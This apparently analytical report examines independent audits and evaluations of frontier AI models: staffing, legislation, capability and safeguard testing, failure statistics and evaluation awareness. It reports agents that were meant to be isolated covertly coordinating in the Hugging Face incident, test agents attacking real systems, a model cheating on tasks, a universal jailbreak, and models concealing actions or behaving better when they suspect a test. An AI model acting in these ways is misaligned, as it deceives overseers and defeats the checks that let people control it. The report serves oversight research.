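METR's inquiry into the Hugging Face incident shows how much a small team can do with generous access and a large computing budget. Two METR staff and a contractor from Redwood Research, another nonprofit, produced *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They spent six days on site at OpenAI and took no payment from it, according to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*. That is 18 person-days, not counting any work they did elsewhere.

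OpenAI's agents had left about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. (A token is a short piece of text, often part of a word.) Three people could not read that much in six days, so they had AI models do most of the reading. Hall and Thompson (2026), in *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, put the cost at roughly $400,000. The team repeatedly asked OpenAI for a higher rate limit, which went from 40 million tokens a minute to 180 million and finally to 400 million.

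Model usage therefore cost about $22,000 for each person-day on site. A researcher on METR's top salary costs about $2,300 per working day, so model usage cost more than nine times as much as staff. An investigation on a tight computing budget would have needed far more staff or left most of the transcripts unread.

The six days produced the first account of the agents' behaviour that did not come from the companies involved. According to InfoQ's summary, *Independent Investigation of Hugging Face Incident Reveals How Agents Collaborated and Behaved* (2026), roughly 700 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another found a way to communicate and together pursued goals that none could have reached alone.

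The investigation did not settle why the models came to behave like this. To find the root cause, investigators would need to run the models themselves and study their training data, as METR had argued before the investigation began (The Decoder, *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*). The team also could not be sure that its AI assistants, which a heading in METR's report calls "often unreliable", had read the transcripts correctly. It could check passages that an assistant had flagged, but noticing what the assistants had missed would have been much harder.

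In October 2026 METR estimated that a rigorous two-month study would cost over $10 million. That is at least 25 times the six-day inquiry's bill for model use, though the study would last only about seven times as many working days. The smaller figure leaves out salaries, so the two may not cover the same costs. Even so, the cost appears to rise steeply when investigators try to explain a model's behaviour as well as describe it.

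### What the laws ask for

An Illinois law passed in July 2026 requires yearly third-party audits that compare what a company does with what it has promised. Irwin calls this "a fairly light touch requirement" but stronger than any earlier measure. The auditor does not have to decide whether the promises were adequate. Auditing a company that promises little will therefore take less work but give a weaker result.

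Massachusetts may go further. In mid-November its Mass Wins Act was in conference, where the two legislative chambers settle their differences over a bill. The act would require a yearly compliance audit and, roughly every four months, an independent evaluation of whether a company's models pose catastrophic risks. The IVOs would get access to models in advance and could question the company. Nat Purser of AVERI told Irwin that ongoing auditing was "a really intensive ask" but not an insurmountable one.

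California's measures deal more with who may do the auditing. SB 813 covers state approval of IVOs, and AB 1405 covers a registry of AI auditors, due by January 2029. A registry can help buyers check whether an auditor has enrolled, and a clear route to approval might persuade new firms to enter the market. Neither will train auditors, and the registry will come too late for a company that needs an audit this winter.

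The federal FRONTIER Act, introduced by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would require independent audits of how the largest AI companies monitor and reduce risk. For the largest developers of frontier models, the auditor would also judge whether those practices were good enough. Irwin thought the bill was unlikely to pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027. If it doesn't pass by then, its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

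Two other members of Congress, Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, are writing a bill that takes the shortage into account. Jacobs told Transformer, the publication Irwin writes for, that the government would do some of the work until there were enough IVOs. This would give the field time to grow, but the government would need to find evaluators too, and the US testing centre has a small budget and has had three leaders since April. Irwin notes that many supporters of IVOs turned to private bodies because they expected government to be too slow.

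Industry groups object that separate state laws would make developers meet a different standard and timetable in each state. The objection has some merit when auditors are scarce, because two audits of the same practices take twice as many people and the public learns little more. It is a reason for states to adopt common rules, which they can do without giving up audits. Audits in Illinois and Massachusetts would both check whether a company follows its own safety practices, so one audit could serve both states if each agreed to accept it.

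### How much work that makes

A simple calculation gives a rough estimate of how many people a regime like the Massachusetts proposal would need. Its assumptions are illustrative, and none of the laws or bills sets the staffing levels it uses.

- The rules cover six developers, the same number that signed the White House accord.
- Each developer has three risk evaluations a year, one every four months.
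- Each evaluation takes eight people 20 working days, or 160 person-days. The 20 days follow the European guidance on how long an evaluation should take.
- Each developer also has one yearly audit of its practices, which takes ten people 20 days, or 200 person-days.
- A full-time evaluator has about 215 working days a year after holidays, leave and training.

Each developer then needs 3 × 160 + 200 = 680 person-days a year. Six developers need 4,080, or the full-time work of about 19 people.

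The figure of 160 person-days is the least certain assumption. METR's recent engagements were much smaller. One METR employee and one from Redwood Research spent three weeks (about 30 person-days in total) trying to defeat OpenAI's internal monitoring of its agents, and they still found a number of new vulnerabilities. But they examined only one system, and an evaluation of catastrophic risk would have to cover at least biology, cybersecurity and loss of control. The table shows how the total changes with this and other assumptions.

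| Scenario | Person-days a year | Full-time people |
|---|---|---|
| One yearly audit per developer and no risk evaluations | 1,200 | 6 |
| Yearly audits, with each evaluation cut to 30 person-days | 1,740 | 8 |
| Main estimate | 4,080 | 19 |
| Main estimate, plus a separate yearly audit for a second state | 5,280 | 25 |
| Two independent teams for every risk evaluation | 6,960 | 32 |
| Eight evaluations a year per developer, one for each of eight releases | 8,880 | 41 |

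Nineteen people is not many for an industry of this size. At METR's top salary, they would cost about $9.6 million a year. If each of the 18 evaluations used as much computing as the Hugging Face inquiry, that would add $7.2 million, bringing the total to about $16.8 million, or about a quarter of what METR raised in six months. If every evaluation were instead as thorough as METR's two-month study, the 18 would cost more than $180 million.

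The estimate also leaves out management, the development of new tests and time between assignments, and it treats evaluators as interchangeable, which Chiodo would dispute. Nineteen full-time people is therefore closer to a minimum than to a hiring target.

### When everyone needs auditors at once

A yearly total also doesn't show when the work has to be done. Suppose one company releases four models in seven weeks, and evaluating each one takes eight people 20 working days. The four evaluations add up to 640 person-days. If they all have to fit into those seven weeks, or 35 working days, they will occupy about 18 people on average. At some point three teams must be working at the same time, which takes 24 people.

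So one busy company can need as many evaluators for seven weeks as all six companies need on average over the year. Two companies this busy at the same time would need about 37 people, slightly more than METR's entire staff in August.

If the evaluators hired enough people for the peak, the extra staff would have too little to do afterwards. They might instead share staff or keep a reserve of trained people who have other jobs, though both would need clearance from the developer and an agreement on conflicts of interest. A regulator could help by spreading the annual audits through the year. It has less control over the timing of evaluations tied to releases, since competing companies often launch within days of each other.

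The Massachusetts schedule would make evaluators' work more predictable by requiring an evaluation every four months, whatever the company has released. But a company could launch a model just after one evaluation and sell it for nearly four months before the next. Tying each evaluation to a release would close that gap, but demand for evaluators would again peak around releases.

### Whether access or capacity is the tighter limit

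METR earlier thought that lack of access held evaluators back more than lack of capacity. If a developer allows five days with a rate-limited connection, a second team of evaluators will add little, because both teams are waiting for the same model. Evaluators could also point out that the developer's most important evidence was inside the company, and that adding outside testers would not give them access to it.

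By August 2026, Barnes was telling Business Insider that the main limit was a shortage of people. Some evaluators still considered access the main limit. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing*, published in late September 2026, argues that existing outside access was too shallow for a meaningful safety assessment. One reason it gives is that many risks depend as much on the procedures around a model as on the model itself, such as whether the company's monitoring covers every place where it uses the model. Testing the model more thoroughly would not reveal gaps in that monitoring.

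Both views can be right because developers give some evaluators more access than others. An evaluator who has only a few days with a model would benefit more from better access than from extra staff. But METR has had people inside Anthropic since October and an agreement with OpenAI since November, and its problem is increasingly finding staff for both arrangements.

Deeper access also requires more people. If all six developers took in six embedded evaluators each, as Anthropic has done, the work would occupy 36 people full time. That is nearly twice the main estimate for periodic evaluations and audits, and one more than METR's entire staff in August. Embedded evaluators would observe developers continuously instead of visiting a few times a year, but the field could not supply that many immediately without taking people away from other work.

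The new access also has limits. Anthropic kept the right to require redactions of some sensitive findings, and Mowshowitz argues that OpenAI's agreements fall short of the employee-level access that its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September. Chiodo, speaking from experience, told Krywko that auditors mainly need access to people, and that an auditor with a million documents gets no more done than one with none. If he is right, a developer has to give up some of its engineers' time, which is scarce too.

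People disagree about whether the supply of qualified people can grow quickly. Chris Painter, METR's president, thinks that clear rules from government or industry would let the field expand very fast, partly because more employees of AI companies might then be willing to join it. Irwin warns that training may take longer than many people realise. Painter could be right about experienced researchers who only have to change employer, while Irwin's warning applies more to auditors and lawyers who would have to learn how AI systems work.

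A third limit is that evaluators do not yet agree on how to measure some of the risks, and neither more access nor more recruitment would change that. Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR investigators of the Hugging Face incident, wrote in a personal capacity in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that the field had no agreed way to test whether more capable AI systems would work against human control or try to take over. Companies report scores on alignment tests, but their training may only have taught the models to do well on those tests. An auditor with full access and a large team could confirm that a company had reported its scores accurately and still not know how much risk remained.

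## Testing capabilities and safeguards in days or weeks

Evaluators have fairly settled methods for testing whether a model has a dangerous ability and whether its safeguards keep people from using that ability. An evaluator with three days follows much the same steps as one with four weeks, but does less at each step or skips some, so they can support fewer claims.

### The steps of an evaluation

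The table lists the steps in order. The last column is a judgement from published cases, since evaluators rarely list everything they left out.

| Step | Work possible before access | Scarcest people | Effect of a short deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agree the question and threshold | All of it | Specialists in the risk, such as virologists | Small |
| Set up access | Some | Engineers, including the developer's | Fewer versions of the model |
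| Debug the test | Some, with public models | Engineers | Broken runs may go unnoticed |
| Elicit the best performance | Little | Researchers who know new models well | Usually the first cut |
| Run the test | None, but software does most of it | Few | Fewer attempts and smaller budgets |
| Read the transcripts | None | Researchers and specialists | An early cut, with more left to AI graders |
| Compare with human baselines | Nearly all | Experts willing to take the test | Comparison with older models only |
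| Report | A full draft | Senior reviewers | Less checking |

The threshold is the result that would change someone's decision. UK AISI works towards it by first describing how the harm would happen. If the worry is an inexperienced attacker, for instance, the test prompts should be ones such a person would write. The institute also found that a model's performance can differ greatly between areas of cybersecurity, so a low score in one area does not rule out useful help in another.

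The wording of a threshold can determine how evaluators need to test for it. OpenAI's highest cyber threshold, "Critical", covers a model that can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5 placed that model below the threshold, partly because it had limited success in finding and exploiting new vulnerabilities. Testing for this ability requires a target with no planted weaknesses, because a model that finds a planted weakness may not have devised anything new.

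AISI does as much as it can before it connects to the model. Its staff write up the method, the scoring and the form of the headline claims, draft the report, and have all of it reviewed and approved. They leave only the final prompts and tool settings for the testing window, because those depend on the model. Getting the rest approved in advance also makes it harder to choose a flattering or alarming interpretation after seeing the scores.

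When setting up access, AISI asks to speak regularly with the developer's own testers, who know how to get the most from the model, and asks for guarantees that the developer will not log its prompts. A developer that kept the prompts could train a later model on them, even by accident, and the test would lose its value.

The evaluator also has to contain the model. In August 2026, UK AISI reported an incident during a comparison of two cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks for a model to attack. In a small number of the 122 runs, which covered seven models, agents used their internet access to act against real systems. The institute paused its highest-risk cyber tests and resumed most of its work around the start of October (AISI, *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*, 2026). By then, several of its teams had tightened internet access, begun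 monitoring runs as they happened and reconsidered how they design tests. An evaluator that had to make these changes during a one-week audit would have no time left for testing.

Evaluators next debug the test, because a model can fail a task when a tool crashes or the connection drops. METR could not give one of Alibaba's Qwen models a larger budget because the connection was too unreliable. Evaluators can catch many faults earlier by trying the test on public models, but some appear only with the new model. When METR tested OpenAI's o1 in 2024, it improved the software around the model, but many of the failures still looked fixable.

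Elicitation often involves building a scaffold, software that gives the model tools, returns their results and lets it try again. The evaluator should tune the scaffold and prompts on practice tasks and keep the scored tasks separate, or the final score may be too high. Little of this work carries over from one model to the next, so it is an easy step to cut. In its preliminary tests of DeepSeek and Qwen models, METR spent roughly one workday per model on elicitation, less than it had spent on some earlier models.

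Running the test takes computing time and money but few people. Reading the transcripts takes many more people, but an evaluator who skips this step may mistake a model's cheating for skill, or a failure caused by a broken tool for a lack of ability. AI graders can mark open-ended answers against a guide written by specialists. AISI calibrates its graders against marks from human experts, and it can do this before the testing period begins.

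Human baselines also come from earlier work. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that AISI timed human experts on just over a third of its short cyber tasks and relied on experts' estimates for the rest. AISI has few timings for the longest tasks, which matter most for the newest models. To collect more, it would have to pay skilled people to spend a day or more on each task, well before a developer offers access.

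### Why a score is a lower bound

METR tested OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini in 2025 in what it called "a relatively short time", using only simple scaffolds. It expected more elicitation to produce higher scores, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*. METR's results were therefore a lower bound on what the models could do.

AISI's tests of GPT-5.5 show that token limits can affect measured performance. AISI limits each attempt on its short cyber tasks to 2.5 million tokens so that it can compare models from different years. Under that limit, GPT-5.5 succeeded every time on five of the six longest tasks. When AISI removed the limit, the model also succeeded every time on the sixth. In other tests of the model, AISI allowed 50 million or 100 million tokens per attempt, and performance was still rising at those limits.

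Tests with few attempts can overstate or understate a model's capability. In pre-release testing, GPT-5.5 completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network in one of ten attempts. AISI later reported three successes in ten attempts on the same simulation. The difference may be due to chance, since one success in ten is compatible with a true success rate from about 0.3 to 45 per cent, and three in ten with a rate from about 7 to 65 per cent. Even ten failures in ten attempts would be compatible with a model that succeeds about a quarter of the time.

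Having few tasks also makes results imprecise. On AISI's expert-level tasks, GPT-5.5 succeeded at least once in five attempts on 90.5 per cent of tasks (±12.9 points), and GPT-5.4 did so on 71.4 per cent (±19.8 points). These percentages are consistent with a set of only 21 tasks. Repeating the tasks would not narrow the margins much, because most of the uncertainty comes from which tasks are in the set. The evaluator would have to write more tasks before the testing window opens.

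A score can also be too high because the answers were in the model's training data or because the model cheated, as GPT-5.6 Sol did on METR's tasks. The score is a lower bound on the model's ability only after the evaluator has checked for such problems, and only for the ability the test measures. A model that can attack an undefended network might still fail against one with a security team.

An evaluator can sometimes support a claim that a model lacks an ability if the model scores far enough below the threshold. Suppose a model fails even the easy parts of a task after two weeks of serious elicitation. More effort might improve its performance, but probably not enough for it to complete the whole task. A model that completes nine steps out of ten, however, might need only a better scaffold to finish. AISI therefore recommends breaking hard tasks into smaller parts and awarding partial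 credit, so that the evaluator can see how close the model came.

### Two tests of GPT-6.2 Astra

Outside evaluators tested OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra for biological and cyber risks in the autumn of 2026. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) gives unusually full dates. SecureBio received access on 26 October, delivered preliminary findings on 30 October and sent its final report on 13 November, four days before the release. The preliminary findings took five weekdays from first access, and the final report took 15.

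SecureBio tested several versions of one checkpoint with different safeguards. One had no biological filters, another, which SecureBio calls "railfree", had neither filters nor safety training, and others had the full protections planned for the public product. Comparing them let SecureBio separate what the model could do from what each layer of protection blocked.

The team used question sets, long tasks for AI agents, a test of which questions the model refused, and hands-on sessions with virologists. The version without filters scored about 61 per cent on the Virology Capabilities Test, compared with 21.6 per cent for the expert baseline and about 58 per cent for the earlier GPT-6 Astra. It also scored about 61 per cent on an updated test that is harder to pass with shortcuts. It did slightly better than its predecessor on human pathogens but worse on molecular biology and highly specialised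 biology.

The railfree version was strong on the agent tasks too. It was asked to rebuild published biological AI tools from the scientific papers alone, and in some cases it did better than the published results. It scored 69.8 per cent on a test of getting past the checks that DNA suppliers run on orders, slightly below GPT-6 Astra's 72.8 per cent. SecureBio concluded that the model was highly capable but not a distinct step up from earlier ones.

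These numbers are evidence of the model's knowledge and computer-based skill. They exclude questions the model refused, so they do not measure how much help a member of the public could get. They also do not show whether a novice with the model could complete the laboratory work. Testing that would require a human uplift study, which compares people who have the model with people who have only ordinary tools such as internet search. AISI considers such studies too slow to run for every risk.

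The cyber test was harder to build. *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), by AISI's Cyber and Autonomous Systems team, describes a cyber range called Zero Energy, which simulates the network of a company doing sensitive research. Security experts reviewed the design, and the builders did not deliberately include a way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both Astra models solved the range in every completed run without human help, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

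Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, at a median cost of about $168 each. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 completed runs, at a median of $429, and an infrastructure fault ended a twelfth run early. Twelve successes in twelve runs are strong evidence, but they are still compatible with a true success rate as low as 78 per cent.

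AISI spent five months designing, building and securing the range. At the median cost per run, the 12 runs with GPT-6.2 Astra would have cost about $2,000 in total, and the fastest took 5 hours and 18 minutes. A short window was enough because AISI had already done most of the work. But the models solved the range the first time AISI used it, so AISI now needs a harder one to measure further progress.

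The test had important limits. AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards, and no security team was watching the network. The range was smaller than most corporate networks and had no cloud systems or real users. A setup error also gave the models more access to internal systems at the start than AISI had intended, as if an attacker already had a foothold.

AISI calls the result "a floor, not a ceiling". That is reasonable for what the models can do once they have some access to the network, but the runs did not properly test breaking in from outside because of the setup error. AISI plans to test the two starting points, inside and outside the network, separately in the next version. The result still supports OpenAI's rating of the model as "Critical", since the models found and carried out a new attack on a hardened network. It does not show that a member of the public could use the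 released product to break into a monitored company.

CAISI's earlier work on GPT-5.5 shows why evaluators combine methods. The model beat previous GPT models on CAISI's hacking challenges and on a test of finding vulnerabilities, but CAISI's specialists saw only a marginal improvement over GPT-5.3-Codex when they worked with it directly. Someone who saw only the benchmark scores might have expected a bigger practical difference.

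### Counting rare failures

Some claims concern how often something happens, such as a model deleting a user's files without permission. If there are no failures in *n* independent runs, the exact 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), which the earlier 3/*n* rule approximates.

Suppose an evaluator can make 20 runs an hour, day and night, for a total of 1,440 runs in three days. If none fails, the failure rate could still be about 0.21 per cent, or about 21,000 failures in 10 million uses. A failure that occurs once in 10,000 runs would have only a 13 per cent chance of appearing (1 − 0.9999^1,440). The next table extends the example to two and four weeks, including weekends.

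| Time | Clean runs | Highest compatible failure rate | Failures that rate allows in 10 million uses | Chance of seeing a 1-in-10,000 failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 days | 1,440 | 0.21% | 21,000 | 13% |
| 2 weeks | 6,720 | 0.045% | 4,500 | 49% |
| 4 weeks | 13,440 | 0.022% | 2,200 | 74% |

To have a 95 per cent chance of seeing the 1-in-10,000 failure, the evaluator would need about 30,000 runs, or 62 days at this speed. Even one failure in 1,440 runs raises the upper bound from 0.21 to about 0.33 per cent. If the developer then changes the model to fix the problem, the evaluator has to start counting again.

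All these figures assume that the runs are independent. An evaluator who repeats 48 prompts 30 times each also has 1,440 runs, but a model that handles a prompt safely once will often do so again. If every repetition of a prompt gives the same outcome, there are effectively only 48 trials, and the upper bound is about 6 per cent. For cases in between, statisticians often approximate the effective number of runs as *n*/(1 + (*m* − 1)ρ), where *n* is the total number of runs, *m* is the number of repetitions per prompt and ρ is the correlation between repetitions. A correlation of just 0.1 would reduce the 1,440 runs to about 370 and raise the bound to about 0.8 per cent.

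The prompts also have to represent real use. If customers will run the model for hours on messy company files, 1,440 short tests on tidy files may be a poor guide to the failure rate they will see. A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. Running more of the same tests would not correct either problem.

### What red-teamers' hours can show

AISI tested GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards before release and found a universal jailbreak, a single technique that works on many different requests. It produced prohibited content for every malicious cyber query OpenAI supplied, and expert red-teamers took six hours to develop it. A simple count of failures could have gone from very low to very high once they found it.

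If experts find no bypass, their report should state how long they tried. If a team's chance of finding a bypass is the same in every hour, the reasoning used for clean runs also applies here. After *T* hours without success, we can say with 95 per cent confidence that the average time to a bypass is at least about *T*/3. So even after 40 unsuccessful hours, a similar team might be able to bypass the safeguards in about 13 hours on average.

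The calculation favors the developer, because attackers may have better ideas than the red team, or there may be far more of them. A thousand amateurs who each spend an hour put in 25 times as much work as the team in the example. Once one of them publishes a method, the others can use it. The red team's failed attempts are still useful evidence that the safeguards would slow down people with similar skills and access.

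Another approach is to estimate what an attack would cost. For *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, tested four models under identical conditions, which makes the results a fair basis for ranking them. Its testers broke the safeguards of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for under $300 each, but did not break those of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. A buyer should not assume that the safeguards of these last two models would also withstand new attacks.

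Developers often report refusal rates instead. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests in its tests of cyber jailbreaks, up from 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a large improvement, but Astra still did not refuse about one request in twelve. If each attempt independently had that chance of success, an attacker who tried 20 times would have an 83 per cent chance of getting at least one answer. Real attempts are not independent, and OpenAI also has filters and account monitoring that may stop requests the model does not refuse.

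A useful report therefore identifies which layer failed. In OpenAI's biological tests of GPT-5.5, persistent experts got past the model's own refusals, but a filter caught the most serious cases. OpenAI says its final configuration blocked every serious bypass its outside testers had confirmed in those tests. This is good evidence that the company fixed known weaknesses, but it would take another round of red-teaming to learn whether the fixes would stop an attack that nobody had tried.

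### Changes after the test

A late change can invalidate a safeguard result, even if the underlying model stays the same. SecureBio tested whether models would help users get past DNA suppliers' checks. Earlier pre-release models refused every request with their filters off, but the first version of GPT-6.2 Astra without filters refused only 2.1 per cent. It sometimes replaced the dangerous sequence with a harmless one and kept helping, which SecureBio still considered a risk because the advice could also apply to harmful sequences.

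SecureBio reported this in its preliminary findings. On 6 November OpenAI supplied new configurations, including a version without filters that refused every request. The versions with full public protections had refused throughout, so the weakness would have mattered mainly if someone bypassed the filters or had permission to use the model without them. In this case, outside testing led to a fix before release. But a safeguard result may not hold after an update, since one that weakened the safeguards could have made a reassuring report false within days.

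After AISI found the universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, OpenAI updated the safeguards several times. AISI then received a version with a configuration problem and could not verify that the final safeguards worked. OpenAI may well have fixed the weakness, but AISI's result is not evidence that it did.

Evaluators may even have to rely on the developer's word for which version is final. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* gives results for a checkpoint that "was stated to be the representative launch candidate", one of several that SecureBio had received. One product name can also cover more than one version. In August 2026 OpenAI gave some ChatGPT users an updated GPT-5.6 Sol while people using its Codex coding tool stayed on the July version, so an audit report that names only "GPT-5.6 Sol" could refer to either.

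Capability results are usually less affected by updates. If a checkpoint could carry out a cyberattack, a slightly later version probably can too, unless the developer removed the ability on purpose. A finding that the model lacked an ability is much more likely to become outdated. After its first tests of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, AISI received a newer checkpoint, which completed a cyber range that no model had finished before.

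An evaluator can limit the problem by repeating a short set of tests on the launch version, including every attack that worked earlier. At 20 runs an hour, a 12-hour night allows 240 runs. If none fail, the evaluator can rule out failure rates above about 1.2 per cent on those inputs. The tests would easily catch a fall in refusals from 100 to 2 per cent, but could miss a subtler change. The developer would also need to keep access open until launch.

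### What each length of test can support

AISI sorts its testing into three levels. Automated tests take a few days, or one to two weeks with quality checks and reporting. The middle level adds custom elicitation and some expert red-teaming, and takes one to two weeks. The deepest level has full red-teaming, sometimes with a human uplift study, and can take several weeks. AISI describes this as an ideal it is working towards. The estimates below also assume that the evaluator has prepared thoroughly, the connection works and staff are available.

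In three days, an evaluator can show that a checkpoint has at least a certain level of ability, or that it did much better than its predecessor on the same tests, but generally cannot show that the model lacks an ability. The evaluator can also prove that a safeguard fails by finding a bypass, and can check whether a list of known attacks still works. If two experts try for three eight-hour days and find no bypass, their 48 hours of combined work are still compatible with a bypass taking 16 hours of work on average.

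Two weeks allow several days of elicitation and time to read the most important transcripts. If the model stays well below a threshold, the evaluator can then report that it did so despite a stated amount of effort. Four red-teamers could put in 320 hours, and if they found nothing, the corresponding average time to find a successful attack would be at least 107 hours. There may also be time to test one fix if the developer delivers it in the first week.

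With 20 business days, the evaluator can red-team in depth, let the developer respond and then test the version that will be released. If four people worked 640 hours between them without a success, that would support a claim that a similar team would need at least 210 hours on average to succeed. If the model fails a test at first, the evaluator could also look for ways to improve its score, which would make a claim that the model can't do the task more persuasive. There would be time for an uplift study only if it was small and the evaluator had already recruited the participants.

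Evaluators cannot establish in days or weeks that a failure is very rare. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a model fails less than once in a million uses, an evaluator would need about three million runs without a failure, which would take 17 years at 20 runs an hour. A thousand parallel connections would cut that to just over six days, if the developer could spare the computing power and the evaluator could write enough realistic and varied tasks.

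## Judging how a model will behave when it is not being tested

Conclusions drawn from clean runs depend on the assumption that a model behaves in use as it does in a test. Evaluators can often accept that assumption for claims about ability, since a model that writes a working attack in a test has shown that it can write one. The assumption matters much more for claims about tendencies, such as a developer's claim that its model is honest, follows instructions or does not work against its users. To assess these claims, evaluators have to judge how the model will act in use from how it acted in a simulation. Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell that it is being tested, makes that judgement less reliable.

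### Why tendencies are harder to test than abilities

An evaluator tests an ability by asking the model directly to show it and prompting persistently. Testing a tendency requires giving the model a chance to misbehave without asking it to, because a model that deletes files on request has only followed instructions. Stronger prompting can therefore spoil a test of tendencies, even though it makes an ability test more convincing. *Investigating models for misalignment*, from the UK institute AISI, calls finding out whether models will misbehave "a significantly harder scientific problem" than finding out what they can do.

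In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) gave four models the role of research assistant in a simulated AI company and looked for signs that the models would sabotage safety research. They also examined whether the models could tell the simulation from real use.

Developers run similar tests on a larger scale. For Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic had another AI model play the users and tools in about 2,400 investigations, which started from some 770 scenarios and involved around 100,000 queries. Anthropic warned in the system card that a low score for a behaviour was not a strong guarantee that the behaviour would never appear in real use. In a small pilot that gave the model a graphical desktop, Anthropic found some kinds of misuse that were absent or much rarer in text conversations.

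### Why more runs may not help

Suppose a company wants an AI agent to process invoices, and the agent can delete its own activity logs. Model A never deletes them, while Model B deletes them in 5 per cent of real jobs but never when it recognises a test. The evaluator builds a simulated accounts department with invented suppliers, and Model B recognises it as a test every time.

Both models still have a clean record after 100,000 runs, just as they did after 1,000. Each model was equally likely to produce a clean run, so even a large number of clean runs gives the evaluator no reason to think the company is buying Model A rather than Model B. The usual calculation would put the failure rate below 0.003 per cent, but Model B's real rate is more than 1,600 times higher.

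A less perceptive model would fail to recognise some of the tests, and only those runs would be evidence of how it behaves in use. For a model that always behaves well when it recognises a test, the table shows the highest failure rate in real use that is consistent, at 95 per cent confidence, with no failures in testing.

| Share of test runs the model recognises | After 1,000 clean runs | After 10,000 clean runs |
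|---|---|---|
| None | 0.30% | 0.03% |
| 50% | 0.60% | 0.06% |
| 96% | 7.2% | 0.75% |
| All | No limit | No limit |

More runs help in the middle rows, but the evaluator has to know which row applies. If a model recognises a test without mentioning it, which can happen, the evaluator cannot count the runs in which it suspected nothing. Those runs may also be the ones that offer little temptation to misbehave.

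### How often models suspect a test

In December 2026 AISI published results from its pre-release testing of several models. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96 per cent of cases. AISI was tracking the properties that let people oversee AI agents, for example by reading the agents' reasoning. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues concluded in the technical report on the same work, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), that many of these properties were weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

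A model that considers in 96 per cent of tests whether it is being tested may not believe that it is, and may not act differently if it does. The effect on test results also depends on how often the model has the same suspicion in real use. Suppose a model misbehaves 5 per cent of the time when it does not suspect a test, and never when it does. If it is suspicious in 96 per cent of tests, it will misbehave in 0.2 per cent of them. If it is suspicious in only 10 per cent of real jobs, it will misbehave in 4.5 per cent of those, more than 20 times the tested rate. But if it is suspicious in 90 per cent of real jobs, the real rate is 0.5 per cent and the test was a fairly good guide. An outside evaluator with a week of access to an unreleased model has no real jobs to compare with the tests.

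When Anthropic analysed Mythos 5.2, it tried to count only the cases in which awareness of being tested affected the model's behaviour. An investigator with tools for examining the model's internals reviewed each transcript from the automated audit, and a judge scored it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that the internal signs of awareness were connected to a concrete choice the model made. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43 per cent of Mythos 5.2 transcripts reached that score, compared with 36 per cent for Opus 5.5, 35 per cent for Mythos 5.1 and 32 per cent for Opus 5.

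These numbers do not conflict with AISI's, because the two teams used different tests and counted different things. But as cheema objects, Anthropic gave little or no estimate of the direction or size of awareness's effect on the model's behaviour. A reader who knows that awareness shaped a choice in 43 per cent of transcripts still cannot tell how much to adjust the reported rate of misbehaviour, if at all.

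One earlier experiment measured how a model's reasoning about being tested affects its behaviour. Apollo Research and OpenAI edited the reasoning that OpenAI's o3 model wrote before acting, then counted its covert actions, meaning those it concealed from the people it worked for. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) reports that removing passages in which o3 speculated about being in a test raised the rate of covert actions from 13.2 to 24.2 per cent. In a separate comparison, inserting such passages lowered the rate from 24.5 to 18.6 per cent. Because the researchers changed the reasoning themselves, this is much better evidence of cause and effect than a correlation would be. But they tested an old model in artificial scenarios, so evaluators should not use the same ratio to correct a new model's scores.

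### Who the model thinks is asking

A model can also respond to the person in front of it. In August 2026 the research organisation Transluce published a study of this by Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues, in *User awareness in frontier models*. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, puts the email address of a logged-in user where the model can read it. The researchers used this to present Claude with 280 identities in four equal groups:

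- well-known people in AI, many of them safety researchers
- invented people with the same employers
- celebrities from outside AI
- ordinary Americans.

The test covered four kinds of task for each identity, with 100 items in each set-up. Claude had to predict its own behaviour in ethical dilemmas, estimate its chance of solving hard problems, grade answers and handle borderline requests. The right response to an item did not depend on who was asking.

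On average, Claude treated famous people in AI slightly differently from ordinary users. Its confidence that it would act as it had said was 1.4 percentage points lower with them. The differences were much larger for some individuals. With Amanda Askell, who leads Anthropic's work on Claude's character, Claude's confidence was 5 points lower, and it was 7.3 points less likely to treat borderline requests with suspicion. With the linguist Emily Bender, it was 14 points more likely to treat such requests with suspicion.

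The researchers repeated two of the tasks on 24 models from six families, comparing Askell with ordinary users. Confidence was lower for Askell in 22 of the models, and statistically significantly lower in 16. They had picked Askell because the effect was among the largest in the main run, so the result is not typical of researchers in general. When they ran all 280 identities on the Chinese model GLM-5.2, Askell ranked only 45th. Zhong and colleagues did not find the shifts obviously harmful, and the rate of outright refusals barely changed. Their confidence measure also relies on a model's predictions about itself, which may differ from its actual behavior.

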